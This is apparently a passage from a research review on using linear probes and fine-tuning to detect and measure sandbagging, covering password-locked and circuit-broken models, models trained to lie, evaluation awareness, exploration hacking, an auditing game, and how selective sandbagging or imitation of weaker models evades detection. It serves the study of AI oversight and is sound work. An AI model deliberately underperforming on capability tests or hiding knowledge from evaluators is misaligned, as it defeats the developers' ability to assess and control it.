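External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. One takes the probability that the model writes a given answer, and another asks the model whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of "True". The internal method is a linear probe that takes the hidden state after the question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether that answer is right. It scores one answer at a time, whereas the answer probes discussed so far choose among fixed options.

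For example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and its probabilities of writing each answer ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking Gemma to check each answer ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. On this question, *K* is 1 for the probe, 60% higher than the 0.625 for the best external method.

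The study's headline figures are relative differences of this kind, not percentage points of accuracy, so a developer can't add them to a behavioural score. The probe beat the best external method for every model and type of question, by an average of 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and 40% over all three models. If the best external method ranked 50 out of 100 pairs correctly, a 57% gap would mean the probe ranked about 78 correctly, and a 14% gap would mean it ranked 57.

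Gekhman and colleagues also measured accuracy when the probe picked the best of the 1,000 sampled answers. Gemma's score rose from 22.7% to 23.7%, Llama's from 22.1% to 25.4% and Mistral's from 18.8% to 22.0%. Gemma, which had the 57% gap, gained less than the model with the 14% gap, which gained about three points.

The gains were small partly because the right answer was often missing from the samples. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers added the missing answers before the probe chose, accuracy rose to 27.6% for Gemma, 34.5% for Llama and 33.9% for Mistral, which is 5 to 15 points above the models' ordinary answers.

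In this comparison the probe, but not the model, gets a list containing the right answer. On a multiple-choice test the model sees the options too, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that a probe would find a lot on such a test.

Rana's results suggest that this makes a large difference. He asked four models about 2,256 facts with 62 possible answers (countries, cities, languages or sports). To read an answer from the hidden state, he this time averaged the states for questions with the same true answer, then picked the answer whose average was nearest. This identified the right answer for 75% of questions in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 63% correctly. In the other three models the difference was between 6 and 13 points. But the readout chose from only 10 to 24 candidates, while the model had to name the answer unaided.

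When Rana showed Llama 3.1 8B four options, it chose correctly in at least three of the four orders of the options on 60% of the questions it had previously got wrong. If it also kept its earlier correct answers, its score would be about 85% (0.63 + 0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85). That is higher than the 75% from the hidden state, although choosing from four options is easier than choosing from 10 to 24. Qwen 2.5 7B corrected 54% of its mistakes and Gemma 2 9B corrected 52%, but Llama 3.2 1B corrected only 6%. In the three larger models, showing the options therefore brings out much of the knowledge that an open question misses. This fits the near-zero gaps that Park and colleagues found on science questions, where the model had already seen the options.

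### Large gaps on other tasks

The most striking difference between probing and prompting comes from a test on Latin sermons. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a phrase from a sermon by Augustine and a list of candidates, some of which paralleled the phrase in form or meaning. They scored how the candidates were ranked by mean average precision, which is 1 when every true parallel ranks above all other candidates. A probe scored 0.93, and the prompted model scored 0.18.

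They conclude that the model encodes the structure but can't access it through prompting. However, parallel phrases tend to stand close together in a sermon, and ranking the candidates by distance alone scored 0.98. The probe used hidden states from the complete sermon, which could carry information about position, while the prompted model received 20 candidates in random order with only 50 tokens of context. The difference between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore come mostly from position information that the prompt left out. On a second task, matching short stories that illustrate the same proverb, probing and prompting both scored about 0.35. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.82 when prompted, so the task was possible, but probing the small model didn't reveal any more ability than prompting did.

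*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) provides a clearer case of a model failing to use information it has. Its prompts assign a word to a name, such as "apple" to KEY1, and then add filler text and a competing assignment before asking for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word in 20% of trials. In the trials where it gave a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, where chance was 2%. With more filler or a harder version of the task, the probe recovered the right word in between 12% and 39% of such trials.

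In a related test, repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. In such a case, a high probe reading correctly indicates that a better prompt could help. But the right word was in the prompt from the beginning, so the experiment shows that a model can lose track of information it has just read. It does not measure how much stored knowledge a model fails to express.

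Probes can also find more than a model says when the model refuses to answer, even if it isn't trying to deceive. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals, to get chat models to give numbers they normally withhold. Linear probes could often predict those answers from the models' hidden states for a harmless sentence, with correlations above 0.8 in some cases. Probes trained on the models' earlier versions, before chat training, sometimes worked on the chat models too. Training a model to refuse can therefore leave the refused information readable in its hidden states.

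This study used the models' own jailbroken answers as labels, and many of the questions had no reliable true answer, so the correlations do not measure accuracy. A developer who wants to remove refusal as a cause of low scores can more simply use the helpful-only version of the model.

### What gap to expect on a test of dangerous knowledge

The WMDP questions resemble those in MMLU STEM, one of the tests on which Park and colleagues found almost no gap. Both tests have four options per question, and MMLU STEM includes college biology, college chemistry and computer security. This suggests that an honest model's probe reading on WMDP should be close to its behavioural score.

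Some difference will still arise by chance. If the probe and the model disagree on 10% of questions, as on MMLU STEM, the standard error of the gap on a 500-question test is at most

√(0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.014.

If a developer expects no gap, the measured gap should therefore usually fall between −3 and +3 points. The invented model's 25-point gap is far outside this range, and larger than all but one of the 22 gains Park and colleagues measured for their two main models. A gap that large on a test of dangerous knowledge would need an explanation, such as concealment or a shortcut the probe has learned.

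The proposed rule would therefore rarely change the decision about an honest model on this kind of test, because the probe could do so only if the model's score was already within a few points of the threshold.

This expectation may be too low for obscure facts. MMLU covers standard academic subjects, whereas some hazardous facts may appear in very few documents. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, on four-choice questions about subjects that appeared exactly once in that data. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6% correctly, while a linear probe scored 84.3%.

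The 31-point gap differs from the one the developer would measure, because the probe predicted whether the model's answer was right and did not choose among the options. Even with a perfect detector of wrong answers, guessing among the three remaining options would raise the score to only about 69% (0.536 + 0.464 / 3 ≈ 0.69). Ye and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two figures behind the gap, and compare the ranks of the results instead. By that comparison, the smaller models encode more about rare facts than their answers show, and the difference narrows in larger models. Ordinary prompting with five worked examples also raised the 7B model's score, to 63.3%.

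Rare facts are thus the most plausible reason a probe would find more than an honest model says on a dangerous-knowledge test, but these results don't show how large the gap would be. To measure it, a developer would need an answer probe like the one Park and colleagues used, trained and tested on questions about rare facts. Judging by the reasoning tests, questions that need calculation or several steps of deduction could add a few points to the gap.

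None of these experiments probed a frontier model. Outside researchers usually can't, because they lack access to its hidden states, but a developer can probe its own model. The developer could first measure the gap on harmless science questions of similar difficulty and rarity, using the same model, prompt format and number of training examples. If the gap were 2 points on those questions and 25 on the dangerous ones, the developer would have evidence from its own model, and not just from small ones, that something unusual was happening.

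## Can a probe still read the answer when the model is hiding it?

A developer most needs a second measurement when a model is sandbagging, because the behavioural score then understates what the model can do. Whether a probe can provide one depends on how the model arrives at its wrong answers. Suppose the model answers A to the enzyme question, where B (reverse transcriptase) is correct. It may have worked out B in its middle layers and replaced it with A in later ones, in which case a probe can find the right answer in the hidden states in between. Or the model may have recognised a biology test and settled on A without retrieving the relevant facts about enzymes. Those facts are still in the weights, but no hidden state contains the answer, so the probe does no better than guessing. A developer who treated that reading as an upper bound would wrongly conclude that the model has no knowledge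 of biology.

### Clues in the wrong answers

Clinicians face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. On a test with two options per question, a patient who remembers nothing scores about 50%. A patient who scores far lower must know the right answers, because nobody could avoid them so reliably by chance.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) applied this reasoning to three small language models on ten-option questions. When told to underperform, none scored below the 10% chance rate in any of four subjects. Llama 3 8B changed its behaviour most, but mainly by picking the fifth and sixth options, which made up 58% of its answers. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 points on questions where the fifth option was correct. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) confirmed this preference for certain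 positions by rotating the options. A model can answer this way without knowing the right answer, although it may still have worked it out. Cacioli also told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, and Qwen 2.5 7B then scored as low as 2.4%. It could therefore find right answers and avoid them, but it did not do so when told to underperform.

Some frontier models score below chance when told to underperform. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 four-choice reasoning questions on which it normally scores 97%. When they asked it to perform at 20% of its ability, it scored 1.2%. Guessing would have yielded about 25%, so the model must have worked out nearly every answer, either in its hidden states or in written reasoning.

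Gan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score lower by imitating a weaker one. At the strongest setting, the model answered D in 97% of its new mistakes. At a milder setting, it added a nearly constant amount to the score for D, which caused much of its loss in accuracy. Subtracting that constant raised accuracy from 53% to 73%, compared with 90% for the original model. The earlier proof about the final hidden state covers this kind of correction, so the best linear probe on that state must reach at least 73% on the same questions. In this model, a large part of the missing ability was still readable just before the answer.

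### The "quirky" models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early direct test. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 models. Every prompt contained a name, and the models learned to answer correctly if it was Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it was Bob. For sums, Bob's mistake was to accept a result whose first digit was one too high, so a model should accept 21 + 14 = 35 after "Alice" and 21 + 14 = 45 after "Bob". It should reject 21 + 14 = 38 after either name, so a probe cannot recover the truth just by reversing Bob's answers.

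Mallen and colleagues measured their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would get 1. At the final layer, a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.867, and one trained on the correct answers in Bob's contexts scored 0.862. Training the models to give Bob's answers therefore removed almost none of the information that a linear probe could read.

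The study's better-known figures concern a harder problem. An overseer may want the truth about questions that no human can check, and then has no correct labels for the contexts in which the model is untruthful. Mallen and colleagues imitated this situation by training probes only in Alice's contexts and testing them in Bob's. They reported the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

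The ceiling is the AUROC of a truth probe in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe that predicts Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, scored against the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested it on Bob's hardest quarter, it recovered 75%. Its AUROC in that test was about 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

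A developer with an answer key doesn't need the probe to transfer in either of these ways. It can train the probe on questions from the dangerous test, under the same conditions in which it suspects the model of sandbagging. The comparison between 0.862 and 0.867 is therefore closer to the developer's situation than the transfer figures of 89% and 75%. Those figures would matter if the developer had too few dangerous questions and trained the probe on harmless ones, which the model has no reason to get wrong on purpose.

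The models in this study were unusually well suited to probing, because fine-tuning taught them the correct answers alongside the false ones. These figures are also AUROCs rather than accuracies, so none of them can be substituted for the 70% in the running example.

### Why the probe should learn from the hidden answers

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail if it learns only from honest behaviour. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B using rewards, and it lied to the rival every time. Probes trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival could still read the true bit from the model's hidden states when it lied, with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on the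 same hidden states, which could wrongly suggest that the model had replaced the truth with its opposite.

With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training labels cannot show which one the probe has learned. With a rival, they are always opposites, so a probe that reads the model's upcoming answer ranks nearly every case the wrong way round. Testing the probe on additional honest conversations does not reveal the problem. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfect with the ally, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

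The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe's score stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. So the model worked out the bit when instructed to lie, although in a repeat of this test it lied in only 55% of such conversations.

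Other kinds of lying cause similar failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of truth also worked on other kinds, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. A low reading from a probe trained only on honest answers is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

### Answer probes on locked models

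Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested an answer probe on models that hide their answers to WMDP questions. These included a password-locked Gemma 2 9B and a circuit-broken version, meaning that further training had pushed its hidden states away from their usual values whenever the password was missing. The method resembles a police technique in which an examiner mixes a true detail of a crime with invented ones and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one.

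Dingeto uses the hidden state at the last token of each answer option, not the one just before the model answers. Over a set of training questions, the probe learns a single direction *w*, the average difference between the state for the correct option and the states for the wrong ones. For a new question it gives option *j*, with hidden state *x*ⱼ, the score

*r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*

and picks the option with the highest score. The training questions are ones that the model answers correctly when it is honest. In one test with Gemma, ten of them were enough for the probe to identify 82% of the hidden answers.

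| How the model hides its answers | Questions it knows | Questions it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to deceive | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained to answer wrongly | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Password-locked Gemma 2 9B | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken Gemma 2 9B | 90% | about 30% |

These figures are not probe readings for a whole test, because they treat known and unknown questions separately. To see what the reading would be, suppose the invented model from the running example is sandbagging. It knows the answers to 60% of the questions and could guess the rest, so its real score would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. If the probe did as well as on the password-locked Gemma, it would read

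0.60 × 0.93 + 0.40 × 0.30 ≈ 0.68.

A reading of 68% is slightly below the model's real ability, so it isn't an upper bound. But it is far above the 45% behavioural score and above the 60% threshold.

The model trained to imitate a weaker one is a more worrying case. The 63% in the table covers only the known questions that the model answered wrongly. Over all the questions it knew, the probe identified 81% of the answers. The same calculation gives 0.60 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 0.34 ≈ 0.62, which is eight points below the model's real ability and barely above the threshold. Imitating a weaker model is also a more plausible way to avoid suspicion than getting everything wrong.

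Unlike Jayabahu's ally-trained probes, Dingeto's method worked even with a direction learned from the original, honest Gemma. It identified 82% of the hidden answers in the version trained to answer wrongly. The difference may be that Dingeto's probe reads the option tokens, where the model is not yet about to output a letter, so the learned direction is less likely to represent the answer the model will give instead of the correct one.

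The model also seems to use the information that this probe reads. When Dingeto added the probe's direction to the hidden states of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

### Where a lock acts

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) try to explain what happens between the trigger and the wrong answer. They built 48 sandbagging models from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Some were prompted to answer wrongly, and others were fine-tuned with a password lock. A third group was trained by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever it saw a notice of an evaluation, and the rest were circuit-broken.

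On this account, early layers detect the condition for sandbagging and write a signal along one direction of the residual stream. A later layer uses the signal to settle on a letter, a step that Tan and colleagues call the answer commit. To find the direction *v* at a given layer, they subtract the average hidden state of the sandbagging runs from that of the honest runs and scale the result to length one. They then overwrite the signal with its average honest value *t*:

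*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h* · *v*)*v*.

This edit is a reference graft, the method that *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses for elicitation. The account predicts that a single edit should restore the honest answer if researchers make it between the last write and the commit. If they edit earlier, later layers write the signal again, and by the time of the commit, the letter is already stored in the rest of the hidden state.

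In 28 of the 33 models without circuit breaking, an edit at one layer recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy, and the median recovery was 96%. The layer with the strongest write predicted the best layer to edit, with a correlation of 0.84. No single edit worked in the 15 circuit-broken models. Tan and colleagues attribute this to many layers writing the signal and changing the answer in the same step.

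If the account is right, the layers just before the commit are a promising place for a probe, because afterwards the hidden state is increasingly organised around the letter the model is about to give. Tan and colleagues located the commit by comparing hidden states across questions. They divided the average distance between states that lead to the same letter by the average distance between states that lead to different letters. This ratio falls once the states cluster by the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. But Tan and colleagues did not measure how well a probe can decode the correct answer.

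A successful edit doesn't show that the correct answer was present before the edit. In one Llama model with a password lock, an edit at any layer from 11 to 19 worked, and the model committed to an answer near layer 22. After an edit at layer 11, the model still had more than half of its 32 layers left to work out the correct answer. The edit shows that the lock had not yet destroyed anything the model needed, but not whether the model would have worked out the correct answer without the edit.

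The 15 sandbagging models with an ordinary password lock scored 0% to 4% on science questions where guessing would give about 25%, so they must have used the correct answers to avoid them. But of the 15 trained by reinforcement learning, 10 gave the same letter on every question. Those 10 could do that without working out the answers, so a probe might read the answers well or not at all.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, found further signs that the necessary information remains in the model. They worked with larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and used prompts that encouraged wrong answers. At the last token before the answer, they switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. This restored some of the suppressed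 score in all four models they tested and lowered the honest models' scores by at most 1.25 points. Since the edit affected only the last token, the hidden states at the earlier tokens must still have contained the information the models needed.

These results suggest that a developer should not rely on the final layer alone, even though it is the only layer with a proven bound. Dingeto's probe worked best at layer 24 of 43 and fell almost to its unknown-question level near the last layer. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained in honest contexts carried over best from middle layers, while later-layer probes sometimes reproduced the model's false answers. Probes on the first few layers are no use because they cannot yet tell true from false. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes on the first eight layers of Gemma 2 9B stayed near 50%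 under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. A model may still contain the answer when attempts to unlock it fail. Single edits failed to unlock any of Tan and colleagues' circuit-broken models, but Dingeto's probe still identified 90% of the known answers in a different circuit-broken model.

### Probes that detect hiding but not ability

A deception probe doesn't estimate a model's accuracy. If a model scores 45%, the probe might flag every answer whether the model's real ability is 50% or 90%. A probe for evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is being tested) is even less direct evidence of hidden ability, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

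Dingeto turned the answer probe into such a detector by subtracting the probe's score for the model's answer from its score for the option it ranked highest. A large difference suggests that the model is hiding the answer. On WMDP questions, the detector separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89 for the password-locked model and 0.85 for the circuit-broken one. A detector that used only the models' outputs reached 0.85 and 0.86, because both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Combining the two detectors raised the figures to 0.93 and 0.90. These are good results for deciding which questions to investigate, but AUROC doesn't measure how many questions the model could have answered.

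Other detectors look for anything unusual inside the model. Mallen and colleagues recorded the normal outputs of their truth probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on new questions differed from these. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also found a strong anomaly when a sandbagging Gemma 2 model answered ordinary multiple-choice questions. A developer could treat such an anomaly as a reason to look for hidden ability, but would still need an answer probe or elicitation to measure that ability.

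*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures evaluation awareness with an "activation oracle", a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The researchers insert a hidden state from the tested model into the oracle, ask whether that model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and compare the oracle's scores for the two words. The result may explain why a model is sandbagging, but it doesn't show which answer option is correct.

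Sandbagging detectors also need examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, which can be hard to label. Taylor and colleagues note that a model in their auditing game may already sandbag without being told to, so the examples labelled honest could be wrong. Training a probe on an answer key avoids this problem, because the correct letter doesn't depend on what the model intends.

### How far locks resemble real sandbagging

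Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to sandbag. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish such cases from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from a model's own learned objectives. The more closely the two resemble each other, the more a developer can infer from a successful probe.

Whether a probe can read the answer depends partly on how researchers make the model hide it. If they train a model to give a wrong letter on every multiple-choice question, it must first identify the right one, so the answer is probably readable. A model trained to imitate a weaker one, like the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, can miss many questions without working out the answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a "classifier" model built for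 comparison, whose task was to find security flaws in code. A small added network used the hidden states to predict whether a flaw was hard to find, and if so, made the model answer "secure", so the model didn't need to identify the flaw.

Password locks may also hide answers less well than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. Finke and colleagues found that a password-locked model revealed 0.7% of the hard flaws under a simple prompt, 39% after ten rounds of questioning by another model, and 61% after two training steps on a weaker model's answers. They then trained a more resistant model, which revealed none under any of the prompting methods and at most 8% after the short training attacks. It still named the flaws in its private reasoning about as often as the original model. They did not try methods that use its hidden states. A probe placed after that reasoning would read the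 flaws easily, but so would anyone who could see the reasoning. A harder test would be a model that is just as resistant but doesn't write the flaws down.

Some experiments come closer to testing a model that decides for itself to hide an answer. *Propensities Please* (2026) trains models on invented documents about their situation, then gives them ordinary questions with a notice that presents the questions as part of a fictional test of dangerous capabilities. The prompt contains no password and asks for the best possible answer. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if the model answered the same question correctly without the notice and its transcript shows that it chose the wrong answer deliberately. These models test answer probes better than password-locked models do, because the researchers influence why the model hides an answer but not how it does so.

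When a model sandbags on its own, an answer probe can credibly find hidden knowledge but can't yet reliably rule it out. A high reading would fit what researchers have seen in most locked models. A low reading could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it avoids working out the answer, and the developer would need other evidence to tell which.

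## How do probes compare with fine-tuning as a way to bound capability?

When a low probe reading leaves a developer unsure whether a model lacks knowledge or is hiding it, the developer can use fine-tuning elicitation, which trains the model itself instead of a separate classifier. Suppose the developer in the running example fine-tunes the model on 500 of the 1,000 questions, and the model then scores 70% on the other 500. This shows that the fine-tuned model can use the information, but the training may have added some of that ability.

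How the fine-tuned score, *F*, relates to the best score that any allowed elicitation could produce, *C*, depends on who can fine-tune the model. If users can download the weights, fine-tuning is an allowed method and *F* is a lower bound on *C*, because somebody else might train the model better. If users can only write prompts, training may add ability that no prompt would bring out, so *F* may be higher than *C*. The developer can then hope that *F* is an upper bound, but only experiments can show how often it is.

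In principle, full fine-tuning can match any linear probe on the final hidden state. The model's scores for the four letters are *z* = *Uu*, and fine-tuning can change every weight, including the rows of *U*. If it replaces them with the probe's weights *W*, the model gives the probe's answers, apart from the effect of the constant *b*. With *θ* standing for all the model's weights,

max accuracy(*θ*) ≥ max accuracy(*W*, 0).

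Given enough training questions, a fine-tuned model should therefore do about as well as such a probe or better. If it scores far lower, the training was probably inadequate. But the fine-tuned model can also learn any shortcut that the probe can learn from the answer key.

### Why training should remove sandbagging

Redwood Research breaks the argument for fine-tuning into premises. The developer splits its tasks into a training set and a test set. A model that sandbags on the test set must also sandbag on the training set, and training must penalise it for doing so through a higher loss or a lower reward. This penalty must then remove the sandbagging on both sets.

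The penalty should work because a sandbagging model has to recognise the test and decide to do badly, and training can lower the loss just by removing that step. Removing refusals is a similarly small change and takes very few examples, whereas learning a new subject takes many more. If a handful of examples raises a model's score by 25 points, the model probably had the knowledge already.

Fine-tuning may never penalize a model that sandbags selectively. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and a model that holds back only on the task about collusion. If that task is in the test set, training doesn't penalize the sandbagging. A random split of 1,000 similar questions makes this less likely, but developers sometimes keep the two sets different on purpose so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. A model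 might also notice that somebody else wrote the demonstrations, imitate them well during training, and go back to sandbagging when it writes its own answers. Developers can make this harder by mixing human and model-written passages irregularly within each demonstration.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so weak demonstrations may not bring out an ability that exceeds the demonstrator's. For example, AI agents on the research-engineering benchmark RE-Bench check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, and might do worse if they copied the experts. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from one model may disrupt the way another has learned to reason. A multiple-choice test with a reliable answer key avoids both problems. Fine-tuning also works on open-ended tasks, where an answer probe has no options to choose from, but its result on those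 tasks depends on the quality of the demonstrations.

Good demonstrations are also expensive, so a developer that can afford only a few may not train the model enough to remove its sandbagging. If the model sandbags on only a small share of the training tasks, training may leave the sandbagging in place, because removing it barely lowers the loss.

When nobody can write a good demonstration but somebody can recognise a good answer, the developer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. If the model never tries the good strategy, training cannot strengthen it. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the model avoids the strategy deliberately. Redwood Research suggests that human overseers could often counter exploration hacking by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so.

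### What password-locked models show

Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters. On three tasks with long answers (writing code, solving mathematics problems and explaining mistakes in code), training on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, it took a few hundred questions. The researchers suggest this is because a complete solution contains more information than a letter and is harder to memorize.

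WMDP has the same format as MMLU, so a developer should expect to need hundreds of labelled questions for fine-tuning, about as many as for a probe. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models on only four multiple-choice questions and repeated the training five times. After full fine-tuning, the models averaged only 28% and 18%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 58% and 51%. A developer who relied on the fine-tuned scores would have missed at least 30 points of ability that an ordinary prompt could bring out. The fine-tuned scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for one model.

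Fine-tuning on more demonstrations doesn't make up for their poor quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their real ability, however many demonstrations they received. The researchers note that Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 had a similar weakness, because the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

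Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password, although the results on MMLU varied with the subject used for training. Fine-tuning on a subject that wasn't locked had little effect. A developer therefore needs questions where the model is sandbagging, whether to fine-tune the model or to train a probe.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In the most successful method, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers trained it on 64 of its best answers. After 50 rounds, it had recovered most of its ability to write code and explain mistakes. In mathematics, the locked model had learned to imitate a model so weak that correct solutions were rare, so there were far fewer good answers to train on. When the researchers trained a model to output random tokens instead, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Greenblatt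 and colleagues had trained their weak models to attempt the tasks, which made some good answers likely, so a real sandbagging model might be even harder to train this way.

Locks that researchers add to a finished model may also be unusually easy to remove. In a small experiment with an artificial task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though this was still a small number of examples.

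### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tried probes and fine-tuning on the same models in an auditing game. A red team built five models, some of which sandbagged, and chose the tests. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, using Llama 3.1 8B as an honest model for comparison. To classify a model correctly, the blue team had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a benign model at most 50%.

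In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to sandbagging after each phase.

| Model | What the red team built | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
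| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team thus classified one model correctly without training (Oak) and two with training (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated, and changing the prompt raised some benign models' scores more than Cedar's. The team's exact probabilities mean little, because the rules gave it a reason to exaggerate them.

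Taylor and colleagues say the team would have done somewhat better if it had trusted its deception probes. The team trained the probes on hidden states from models told to play an honest or a dishonest character while making true or false statements. The probes gave Cedar consistently high scores on many tests. The scores fell when the researchers supplied Cedar's password after the game, which suggests the probes had detected something related to sandbagging.

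However, the probes also responded to harmless habits. The red team had trained Baobab and Oak to use double negatives and repeat the answer options because it expected these habits to trigger the probes, and they did. Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger, more varied set. The blue team checked the probe on Oak by instructing the model to sandbag. The probe's score did not rise, so the team rightly ignored it.

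The game did not include an answer probe, so it doesn't test the proposal directly. An answer probe could not have caught Oak, because hacking challenges have no fixed list of answers. One could have been tried on Cedar with GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. But Cedar imitates a weaker model, and Dingeto's answer probe did worst on a model trained that way.

Fine-tuning worked much better than the blue team's results suggest. For each test, the team took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that was difficult for the tested model. It trained the tested model on this transcript many times and kept the version with the highest test score. This raised Cedar above its password-unlocked score on every test where the team tried it. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking challenges. The researchers did so after the game, and training on a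 single demonstration unlocked Oak too.

A demonstration from GPQA-Diamond raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged on both. Oak sandbagged selectively, so training it on other tests didn't raise its hacking score, a failure that follows from Redwood Research's premises. That result led the blue team to change its correct verdict on Oak to a wrong one. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't raise either sandbagger's score.

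### How fine-tuning overshoots

The demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password had raised it by only 13. So more than 20 points of the gain came from something other than removing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak to use the tools better, or brought out ability that the password did not. Keeping the version with the highest test score also inflates the result a little through luck, just as choosing a probe's layer on the final test inflates the probe's result.

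Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks. A gain of this size is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen, which makes its score almost useless as a measure of its ability at tic-tac-toe.

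These gains are larger than the near-zero gaps that Park and colleagues found when they probed honest models on science questions. The comparison is rough because the models and test formats differ, but it suggests that probes may raise fewer false alarms than fine-tuning on factual multiple-choice tests.

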